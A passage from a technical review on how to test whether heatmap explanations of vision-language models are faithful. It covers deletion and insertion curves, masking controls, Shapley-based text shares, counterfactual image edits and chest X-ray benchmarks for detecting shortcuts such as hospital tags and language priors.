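GridVQA-X is useful mainly because its creators know roughly how each small model reaches its answers. They do not know this about a large VLM that someone else has trained. Qwen3-VL-30B, the largest open model that Belsare and colleagues tried, answered 70% of simple counting questions correctly on sparse relational grids, but only 20% of mixed counting questions with one anchor. Its errors could come from ignoring positions, miscounting, or misperceiving the grid. An auditor with a heatmap for one of its answers would have no reliable reference to compare it with.

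Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a large VLM on the two datasets. They would have to repeat the behavioural checks, because a model with extensive pretraining may have learned several ways to answer and switch between them. It might count all the red squares on crowded grids but use positions when there are only a few objects. A single reference map for the whole model would then be wrong for some of its answers, so the checks would have to cover individual images.

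GridVQA-X also covers only some of the ways a VLM can go wrong. Its generator balances the answers to limit what a model can guess from the text, and its images contain nothing comparable to blur from a portable X-ray machine. A method that failed to expose the counting shortcut might still find a hospital tag, and success on the grids would be little evidence that a method can detect reliance on strong language priors. Belsare and colleagues acknowledge that the grids lack the noise of real images, and they leave VLMs' written explanations to future work.

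Computation time is another obstacle. The number of model runs for MultiSHAP grows with the number of patches times words times sampled subsets. The experiments in *MultiSHAP* used 49 patches and took 70 seconds per example on a laptop, with 128 sampled subsets. With the same number of subsets, LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens and a ten-word question would require roughly 700,000 runs for one answer. An auditor could reduce this by grouping patches, but a small tag might then share a group with part of the chest.

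Newer methods may do better. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents an interaction method for models like CLIP. GridVQA-X did not include this method, and its two MDETR models answer questions instead of scoring similarity. Testing the method would therefore require a similar pair of CLIP-like models with a known shortcut.

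## Testing explanations by removing parts of the input

Training a pair of models with a known shortcut shows how an attribution method behaves on those two models, but an auditor checking a heatmap of the hospital's own VLM needs a test that works on an already trained model. The usual test is ablation, which has two standard forms, deletion and insertion.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion starts from the full image and hides regions one at a time, beginning with the highest-scoring region. Insertion starts from an empty image and reveals regions in the same order. After each step the tester records the probability of the original answer, and the area under the resulting curve is the map's overall score. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly under deletion, which gives a small area, and rise quickly under insertion, which gives a large one.

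Suppose an X-ray has four regions: the hospital tag, the heart, the lungs and the shoulders. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 when all four are hidden. Showing the tag adds 0.6, showing the heart adds 0.2, and showing the lungs or shoulders adds nothing.

| Order of regions in the map | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, heart, lungs, shoulders | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
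| Heart, lungs, shoulders, tag | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.35 |

A random order would average 0.5 on both curves. The map that starts with the tag does better on both, although a doctor would prefer the other map.

On real models, the deletion and insertion curves often disagree. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open VLM. The score is the log-probability of the model's own output, scaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 100. On a captioning dataset, deleting the 15% of pixels each method ranked highest left a score of 64.2 for AttnLRP and 79.3 for TAM, so AttnLRP did better, since a lower score is better in this test. Inserting the top 15% gave 12.1 for AttnLRP and 23.5 for TAM, so TAM did better, since a higher score is better here. On a second dataset, TAM led after 15% of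 the pixels were inserted, but AttnLRP led after 30%.

Some insertion scores were negative. On the second dataset, revealing the 5% of pixels that AttnLRP ranked highest gave a score of −11.8, meaning the original output was less likely than with a blank image. This is hard to explain if insertion only adds information. A few patches of pixels on a blank image look like nothing in the training data, and the model may have been reacting to that.

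### Masked images are strange images

Deletion has the same problem. A grey patch on an X-ray, for example, might resemble an implanted device and change the probability of "yes" for that reason alone.

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each attribution method, the tester hides the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen grey patches throughout training, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Several attribution methods scored close to random rankings on this test, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

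ROAR is of limited use to an auditor because it tests retrained models rather than the one being audited. If the heart and the tag both predict the label, a model retrained without tags can learn to use the heart and keep its accuracy. ROAR would then score a map poorly even though it had correctly identified the tag. The masks can also reveal the label. If the maps for enlarged hearts always cover a wide region, the new model can infer the label from the width of the grey patch. Retraining a large VLM once for every attribution method would also take a great deal of compute.

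Filling the hidden regions with something less conspicuous takes less computation. A method called ROAD estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings, while Ky and colleagues use a heavy blur with a radius of 30 pixels. They replace hidden words with the model's padding token, which normally fills out short inputs, so a question made of padding may be as unusual an input as a black patch.

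No single way of filling in a removed region suits every question. Blurring preserves an image's overall colours and lighting, so a large shape such as the heart may stay partly recognisable. If a model has learned to associate the portable machine's blur with enlarged hearts, blurring a region also adds evidence for "yes".

Since no fill is neutral, the tester also needs to measure the effect of masking the same amount of the image at random. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tests a VLM on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large images. Accuracy was 83.8% on the full images, 77.7% after random masking, and 36.5% after masking the regions that the model's attention map ranked highest. Random masking therefore accounts for about 6 of the 47 points lost by masking the highest-ranked regions.

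Smaller effects are harder to interpret. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) hid the top 30% of patches from three families of VLMs, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 points. If random masking lowered accuracy as much in this test as on V* Bench, it would explain more than half of that fall.

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares several methods with a random control on Qwen3-VL-4B. The test hides the eight cells each method ranks highest in an 8 by 8 grid and counts how many correct answers change. On questions about text in photographs, hiding the cells chosen by the paper's own method changed 53.4% of correct answers, compared with 48.8% for occlusion, 33.2% for TAM, 9.5% for attention rollout, and 8.2% for randomly chosen cells. Blurring the hidden cells instead of filling them with grey changed these figures by less than one percentage point.

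The control has to use the same kind of answers as the test, because some answers are easier to reverse than others. In another experiment in *AnswerMap*, hiding a random region reversed 1.4% of the model's correct claims that an object was present, but 11.2% of its false ones.

The paper's method also partly addresses redundancy within the image. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question appears there. Each cell's score is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and its column. If the heart and the tag would each produce a "yes", strips that contain either one could still score highly. The map would also highlight two empty cells, where the heart's row crosses the tag's column and where the tag's row crosses the heart's column. The map can't show a language prior, because wording that favours "yes"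 raises the score of every strip alike.

### How the ranking depends on the test and the model

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the removal strategy matters. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and applied deletion to 116 test scans in four ways. Black and white fills used values well outside the range of any scan. A third fill used each scan's own lowest intensity. Attention masking takes a patch out of the transformer's calculation altogether, so nothing has to replace it. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

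| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a Grad-CAM variant) | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods do about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. With attention masking, all three clearly beat a random order. The figures in the black column probably reflect the effect of the patches more than the quality of the maps. A few black patches may have been enough to stop the model's output from depending on the scan, whichever patches they were. If that happened, the model's confidence in the correct class would average one third over three classes, and every figure in that column is close to one third.

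The comparison also depends on whether a method produces a separate map for each class, which attention rollout doesn't do. To remove this difference, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout at 0.413 and not far from random at 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from using class-specific maps. An auditor who wants to know why the model answered "yes" should still use them, but the advantage they give is not evidence that Grad-CAM traces the model's calculation better.

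The study covers one task and a model with an accuracy of only 57%. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, is much broader, covering 11 attribution methods, three image models, ImageNet and ten medical datasets. It ranks the methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and stability under small changes to the image, and averages the ranks.

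SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but eleventh on ViT-Base, a transformer, and seventh on CLIP. On the same three models, Grad-CAM ranked fourth, first and second, and occlusion ranked third, fifth and first. ViT-Base and CLIP's image encoder have the same architecture, so the differences in ranking between them must come from training. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that did well on one transformer will do well on another.

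However, the average ranks mix different properties. A method can gain places by being stable, but a map that ignored the model entirely would also be stable. Insertion and deletion ranked methods differently here too. On ViT-Base and ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, but its deletion area was 0.138, twice that of a variant of integrated gradients. The benchmark also discards CLIP's text encoder, so it doesn't cover explanations that score words and image patches together.

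### Answering without the image

Removing the entire image avoids the question of which patches to hide. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their benchmark accuracy when they received no image. The six benchmarks included sets on radiology, microscopy and general medicine. On every benchmark, each model's accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy it gained from adding them.

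Some of that accuracy will come from guessing on multiple-choice questions. A model that can answer without an image may also still use the image when there is one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) addresses this possibility by comparing responses with and without images and labeling the answers that seem to rest on no visual evidence. A linear classifier could then identify such answers from a VLM's internal states while the image was present. This makes it more likely that models sometimes answer without using the image even when they have one, although a classifier can also detect information that the model doesn't use.

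Shapley values offer a way to measure the balance on a single answer without taking one input away completely. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, give every text token and image patch $j$ a Shapley value $\phi_j$ and compute

$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}.$$

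For an answer of several tokens, they calculate the values for each output token, rescale them so that their absolute values sum to one, and average them across the output tokens. They also adjust the number of image patches to the length of the text, so that neither the image nor the text has many more parts than the other.

The experiments covered four 7-billion-parameter VLMs, released between October 2023 and August 2024, with 100 examples per dataset. On questions about everyday photographs, the text shares were 85, 87, 89 and 97%. When the models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 points. A written explanation may therefore draw on parts of the image that contributed little to the answer.

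A high text share doesn't by itself show a language prior, because the text includes the question, and a model can't answer "Is the device on the left?" without it. The text also includes instructions, so its share partly reflects their effect in getting the model to reply with a word like "yes" at all. The share also can't distinguish synergy from redundancy, since image and text get equal Shapley values in both of the earlier games.

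The same paper has better evidence of a model ignoring images. When Parcalabescu and Frank asked BakLLaVA whether captions matched their images, it rejected every caption, right or wrong, and scored exactly 50%. The newest of the four models, mPLUG-Owl3, scored 76%. Yet the two models' text shares on the photograph questions were almost the same, at 87% and 85%.

### Chest X-rays and default answers

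Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) combine several of these tests in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems: five VLMs, two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the X-ray.

The text-only model MedGemma-27B-text was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the VLMs. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes". On questions where the correct answer depended on the X-ray, the best VLM, Gemma-4-26B, beat it by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases.

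The VLMs' apparent reliance on the X-ray depended on how the researchers removed it. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers when it received no image. When it received random noise or a photograph of a cat, it answered "no" to every question about a finding, so it kept only the answers where "no" was correct. Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B also answered "no" whenever they answered at all, though Gemma often refused because the picture contained no chest. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that accuracy without the image reflects a model's default answer and the mix of labels in the test. The headline figures in *MIRAGE* may also reflect these factors.

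Their main test therefore keeps a real X-ray in place. They replace the patient's X-ray with one from another patient who has the opposite label, and count how many correct answers change. As a control, they swap in an X-ray with the same label. They also black out the region that a radiologist marked as showing the finding, and compare this with a mask of the same size at an anatomically similar position. These are the percentages of correct answers that changed:

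| System | Opposite-label X-ray | Same-label X-ray | Marked region hidden | Similar region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 59.5 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Of the five VLMs, LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, and 13.6% when the new X-ray had the same label, so its answers changed about as often whether or not the label did. The other three clearly used the image, but they still kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Each system repeated its behavior on a second set of X-rays, from CheXpert.

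A model that relied on a hospital tag could pass the swap test, because the replacement X-ray comes from a different patient and can also differ in its tags, devices and sharpness. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that these features, rather than the finding, may cause the answer to change.

The image-only classifier shows that a weak masking effect proves little. It receives no text and responded most to the swaps, yet hiding the marked region changed just 6.3% of its correct answers, so the rest of the X-ray must have contained enough evidence. Two radiologists who read masked X-rays also kept most of their correct answers, with one changing 38% and the other 13%.

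The results for enlarged hearts vary even more. Hiding the heart changed 48% of Gemma's correct answers, 35% of MedGemma's, 3% of Qwen's and 1% of the image-only classifier's. The black rectangle is about as wide as the heart it covers, so a model could still compare the rectangle's width with the chest's. Qwen's low figure therefore does not establish that it hardly uses the heart.

The measured effect also depends on where the comparison mask is placed. When it covered a far corner, hiding the marked region changed Qwen's answers 7.7 percentage points more often than hiding the corner did. The difference was only 4.0 points when the comparison mask covered a similar part of the chest.

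### Redundancy and contradictory rankings

Ky and colleagues argue that deletion and insertion fail for VLMs because the image and text can be redundant. If either input alone is enough to make the model certain of its answer, even a perfect map has a deletion area of 1, the worst possible score. Insertion starts with the full text in place, so the probability is already 1 before any patch appears, and even a random map gets a perfect score.

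They illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" Hiding the area inside a person-drawn box around the racket barely changes the VLM's confidence. They treat the box as a perfect explanation that the test unfairly penalises. But if the model answered from the wording alone, its confidence would change just as little, and the box's poor score would be correct.

One study ranked eight attribution methods and a random baseline on three VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5. It scored each by the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, once masking only the image and once masking only the text. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of $\tau=-0.06$ ($p=0.92$), where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. They agreed on the order of 17 of the 36 pairs. The correlation was 0.50 ($p=0.08$) on MMStar, a dataset built to require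 the image, and 0.22 on RePOPE, which asks whether objects are present.

The higher figure for MMStar fits their explanation, but nine entries leave a lot of uncertainty. The rankings could also differ because a method is better at scoring words than patches. AttnLRP might be one such method, since Ky and colleagues had to leave out its recommended rule for vision layers.

Their detailed tables also show that on Qwen2.5-VL, every method's image score is within 0.008 of zero on all three datasets, so a ranking of those scores is mostly noise. When Gong and colleagues deleted pixels for the same model, they found large differences between methods, though they asked it for longer descriptions. The near-zero scores could be due to redundancy or to an error in matching attribution scores to patches.

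The random baseline is also odd. A random order should average zero, because insertion and deletion leave equally random sets of words visible, but it scored −0.633 on RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5 when the researchers masked text. They may have reused one "random" order across questions that all follow the same template. Whatever the cause, this score can't be measuring the quality of an explanation.

### Synergistic faithfulness

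Their alternative masks image and text together. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the top-scoring share $k$ of the patches and of the words, and let $\varnothing$ stand for a fully masked input. For deletion, they compute the interaction between what the map removes from the image and what it removes from the text:

$$\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{del}}(k)=f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)-f(I,\,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,T).$$

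For insertion, they do the same with what the map reveals:

$$\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{ins}}(k)=f(I_k,T_k)-f(I_k,\varnothing)-f(\varnothing,T_k)+f(\varnothing,\varnothing).$$

Synergistic faithfulness is the average of the areas under the two curves:

$$\mathcal F_{\mathrm{syn}}=\frac12\int_0^1\big[\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{ins}}(k)+\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{del}}(k)\big]\,dk .$$

These are the averages over all three VLMs and datasets, with the standard deviation across examples and the estimated gain over random from a statistical model that allows for differences between VLMs, datasets and questions:

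| Method | Synergistic faithfulness | Standard deviation | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.099 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
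| Random | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0 |

Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful, ahead of the two methods designed for VLMs, LLaVA-CAM and TAM. The differences are statistically significant because the benchmark contains thousands of examples, but they are small. AttnLRP's gain is less than a quarter of the standard deviation, so the score is a poor guide to whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

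Much of the gain also comes from one model. On MMStar with InternVL, gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.276 and random scored 0.172, but with Qwen both scored 0.068. Attention rollout, second in this table, was close to random in *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on a newer Qwen model.

The examples don't establish whether the explanations are faithful. In one, a VLM correctly answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph of a boat contains a person. TAM and LLaVA-CAM highlighted the cattle in the middle of the boat, while the person stood at the far right. Highlighting the cattle looks wrong, but it is unfaithful only if the model used the person to answer.

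Ky and colleagues tested the metric by comparing it with an exact Shapley interaction on 200 examples. They made the exact calculation possible by grouping the input into eight players: the top patches, the top words, and six mixed groups for everything else. The Spearman correlation was 0.92, and the new metric took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the exact calculation. This shows that the metric approximates the interaction well, but not that a faithful map should have a high interaction.

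### What the metric does under redundancy

To see when a faithful map gets a high score, suppose that only one patch and one word matter and that the probability of "yes" is always 0 or 1. A perfect map ranks both first, and the worst map ranks both last.

If the model needs both, then both curves equal 1 whenever the map's top share $k$ includes the patch and the word, and 0 otherwise. A perfect map includes them almost from the start and scores about 1. A random map includes each with probability $k$, and so both with probability $k^2$, which gives an area of

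$$\int_0^1k^2\,dk=\frac13 .$$

If either the patch or the word is enough on its own, the signs reverse. The deletion formula gives $0-1-1+1=-1$ once both have been removed, and the insertion formula gives $1-1-1+0=-1$ once both have been revealed. A perfect map therefore scores about −1, a random map about −1/3, and the worst map about 0.

| What the model needs | Perfect map | Random map | Worst map |
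|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and word | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Patch or word | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Word only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The metric still penalises faithful maps under redundancy, which is the problem it was meant to solve, and it penalises more faithful maps more heavily. Its high correlation with the exact Shapley interaction does not fix this, because that interaction is also negative here. Taking the absolute value of each example's score would rank the three maps correctly in this simple game, but real examples may mix positive and negative interactions that cancel out.

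The benchmark's average scores are positive, so cases where the model needs both inputs probably outweigh redundant ones. This is more likely because Ky and colleagues chose datasets whose creators had tried to suppress language priors. The results may therefore reasonably indicate how well methods find combined evidence, but they hardly test the metric where redundancy is strong.

The last two rows matter most for finding shortcuts. If the wording alone determines the answer, hiding patches never changes the output, and the terms in both formulas cancel for any map. A map that correctly puts all its weight on the decisive word therefore scores zero, as does a map that highlights the heart. Every map also scores zero if a hospital tag produces a "yes" whatever the text. If the tag works only when the question mentions the heart, a map of the tag and that word can score highly, but the score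 doesn't distinguish this shortcut from a sound comparison of the heart with the chest.

An auditor can find out which row applies before choosing a test. For the request that begins "Patient with known cardiomegaly", the auditor keeps the question the same and runs the model four times, once for each combination of phrase (included or removed) and X-ray (the patient's own or one showing a heart of normal size). If only the phrase changes the answer, no heatmap of the X-ray can explain it.

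## Testing explanations with edited images and questions

A counterfactual input changes only one thing, whereas swapping in another patient's X-ray changes many at once. Unlike a mask, it replaces evidence instead of just removing it. If a black rectangle covers the heart, the question of whether the heart is enlarged has no right answer, and a model that answers "no" may only be giving its default reply. If an image editor redraws the heart at normal size, the right answer is "no". If the edit removes only the tag, the right answer is still "yes", so a model that switches to "no" was probably relying on the tag. Edits can also test shortcuts that have no location for a heatmap to highlight, such as the portable machine's slight blur. An auditor can add that blur to a sharp X-ray and see whether the answer moves towards "yes".

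### What a fair edit requires

An edit should change only its target. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited photographs paired with yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. GPT-4o wrote a counterfactual version of each question, following examples the researchers had written, such as changing "Is the chair made of wood?" to "Is the chair made of metal?" A segmentation model then outlined the part of the photograph the question was about, and an image editor repainted it to match the new question. The researchers inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the outline.

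The edited image should also look like an ordinary one to the model. Wang, Hu and Jiang compared the original and altered images using features from LLaVA's vision encoder. For questions about colour, the cosine similarity was 0.92 for their edits, 0.60 for masks and 0.69 when a diffusion model redrew the whole picture. For questions about actions, it was 0.85 for the edits and 0.42 for masks. The edits disturb the image less than masks do, but high similarity alone doesn't make an edit good, because an edit too weak to change anything would also score close to 1.

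Even a realistic edit can leave traces, and a model might respond to those. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, therefore pair each edit with a control. They erase a lesion by filling its area with plausible tissue. In a second copy of the image, the same tool fills a region of the same shape somewhere else and leaves the lesion alone. They then compute an evidence sensitivity gap,

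$$\mathrm{ESG}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit}),$$

where a model "denies" a lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case without deciding. A model that always answers "yes" has a gap of zero, and so does one that answers "no" whenever it notices signs of editing.

Their training experiments show that the second possibility occurs. They trained one small VLM on images with erased lesions but no control edits. When they edited healthy tissue with a tool not used in training, the model reported 43.2% of 125 fully visible lesions as absent. Adding control edits to the training data reduced this to 16.0%. The control is imperfect because the erasure is at the lesion and the control edit is elsewhere. In another test with the same tool, a trained model reported 20.3% of intact lesions as absent after an edit to the ring of tissue around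 them, compared with 12.6% after a distant edit.

### Using edits to select X-rays with known evidence

In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) use edits to decide which X-rays can serve as ground truth for heatmaps. They start from three datasets in which experts drew boxes around findings: ImaGenome (1,405 questions), VinDR-CXR (2,108) and PadChest-GR (2,657). Each question has the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and is about a finding the experts marked, so the right answer is always "yes".

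They put these questions to six open VLMs. For each model, a question has to pass three filters:

1. The model answers it correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image editor for chest X-rays, repaints the area inside the expert's boxes to remove the finding, and the model's answer changes.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the boxes, once with the instruction to remove that finding and once with the instruction "No abnormality", and the answer stays the same both times.

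The questions that pass make up MedGround-Bench, which has 1,880 cases in which the model answers directly and 2,060 in which it reasons step by step first. Few correct answers pass the two editing filters. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct and the percentage of those correct answers that also passed both filters. The second percentage is calculated from the published breakdown.

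| Model | ImaGenome, correct | Of these, passed | VinDR-CXR, correct | Of these, passed | PadChest-GR, correct | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5 | 14.8 | 26.1 | 5.4 | 24.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 9.4 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 17.4 | 9.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 84.7 | 3.5 | 58.3 | 8.7 | 47.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.5 | 9.0 | 53.0 | 7.2 | 64.5 | 6.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.9 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 9.7 | 56.3 | 12.7 |
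| MedGemma1.5-4B | 66.3 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 7.6 | 68.2 | 9.3 |

Across all models and datasets, about one in ten correct answers passed. On ImaGenome, Gemma3-4B had the highest accuracy and the lowest pass rate. A model that answered "yes" to everything would always be correct but never pass the second filter, so a strong tendency to answer "yes" could explain Gemma3-4B's high accuracy and low pass rate. The two medical models, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma1.5-4B, had much higher pass rates on ImaGenome but not on VinDR-CXR.

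Xiong and colleagues take these results to mean that many correct predictions don't depend on the region the expert marked. That would explain a failed filter, whether the model relied on a hospital tag or a language prior. But a model that did use the finding could still answer "yes" after it was erased if other signs of disease remained. The edit may also have failed to remove the finding. Specialists checked 36 of Gurram and colleagues' erasures, made with a different tool, and still saw the finding in 16. If RadEdit fails at a similar rate, many of the "ungrounded" answers could be correct readings of findings that are still visible.

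The third filter might also fail a model that reasons correctly about an enlarged heart. A radiologist judges the heart's width against the chest's, so repainting everything outside the heart can remove the chest width needed for the comparison and change the model's answer. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may exclude findings that depend on this ratio.

Their breakdown counts all of these failures together, but separating them would be more useful to an auditor. If a model still outputs "yes" after the finding is removed but switches to "no" when RadEdit repaints the background, it probably relied on evidence outside the expert's box, where a hospital tag would be.

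### How the attribution methods scored

Xiong and colleagues ran 11 attribution methods and their own new method, MedFocus, on the cases that passed. They converted each heatmap into boxes by keeping roughly the top 10% of its scores and drawing a rectangle around each connected patch. The table gives two percentages for direct answers: the overlap with the expert's boxes (the shared area divided by the combined area) and the precision (the share of the highlighted area inside the expert's boxes). "Prompting" means asking the VLM for the coordinates of its evidence. In the variant with MedSAM, the VLM names the region and MedSAM, a segmentation model, outlines it.

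| Method | ImaGenome, overlap | Precision | VinDR-CXR, overlap | Precision | PadChest-GR, overlap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Prompting with MedSAM | 37.6 | 46.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 18.3 | 25.9 |
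| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 50.4 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 33.8 |
| Single attention head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| Prompting | 8.2 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Relevance propagation | 5.7 | 22.6 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |

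Gradient-weighted attention has the highest overlap with the expert's boxes of the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR because it highlights nearly the whole image. Its boxes contain 99.9% of the expert's area on ImaGenome and 100% on PadChest-GR and VinDR-CXR. A box drawn around the whole X-ray would do equally well. Its overlap therefore reflects the size of the expert's boxes, which on average cover about 39% of the image on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDR-CXR.

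With boxes this large, keeping only the top 10% of scores puts a focused map at a disadvantage. To check this, Xiong and colleagues used 144 separate questions to choose a better threshold for three of the methods. Average overlap across all the datasets rose from 13% to 26% for integrated gradients, from 20% to 26% for occlusion and from 14% to 25% for the single attention head. Gradient-weighted attention also averages about 26%. So even after tuning, these methods were no better on this measure than marking the whole image.

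Precision is a fairer measure for a map that highlights only the decisive part of a box, such as the edge of the heart. Highlighting random places would give a precision of about 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDR-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR. Occlusion reached 60%, 22% and 44%, well above chance, and was more precise than MedFocus on the last two datasets. Attention rollout did much worse than chance on all three, although it came second in Ky and colleagues' benchmark. This is another reason not to assume that a ranking from one test will hold in another.

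### MedFocus

MedFocus works like occlusion, but covers parts of the body instead of small squares. It first finds 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a normal one in which the regions are known. It then blacks out a box around each region $c$, giving an altered image $\tilde x_c$, and measures how much less likely the original answer $y_1,\ldots,y_T$ to the question $q$ becomes:

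$$\Delta_c=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;\log P(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})-\log P(y_t\mid\tilde x_c,q,y_{<t})\big).$$

It does the same for four pairs, such as both lungs together, and reports the region or pair with the largest $\Delta_c$. If none of them lowers the answer's probability by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image.

The 54.3% overlap on ImaGenome probably overstates how well MedFocus performs. MedFocus takes its 11 regions from ImaGenome, whose findings are also marked by anatomical region, so it chooses among nearly the same boxes that the experts used. On VinDR-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, it scores only slightly higher than occlusion, at 14.9% against 13.6%. For the 35 ImaGenome cases that involve the heart, the figures are 45% and 39%. The same team designed the method, built the benchmark and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

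Xiong and colleagues also ran a control for the black boxes. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when they covered the region MedFocus had selected, and 0.57 when they covered a region of the same size elsewhere. This suggests that the location matters, but we would expect some difference because MedFocus selects regions that have a large effect when covered. Realistic edits didn't improve the method. When RadEdit filled the boxes with healthy tissue instead, the average overlap fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. Black boxes may remove evidence more completely.

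MedFocus could not identify a hospital tag, because tags aren't among its regions. If a model relied only on the tag, and the tag lay outside every region's box, MedFocus would return the whole image. That might prompt an auditor to look further, but MedFocus would also return the whole image if the question's wording had determined the answer, or if several regions were each enough to produce it.

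### Valid evidence and shortcuts

MedGround-Bench can't show whether any of these methods would expose a shortcut. Its filters keep a case only if the model used the region the expert marked, so they remove cases where it used a tag in the corner. A high score means a method can find valid evidence when the model used it. A method that always highlighted the organ most relevant to the question would also score well, whatever the model had relied on. Prompting with MedSAM, which had the third-highest overlap on ImaGenome, is close to such a method because the VLM only has to name a sensible region.

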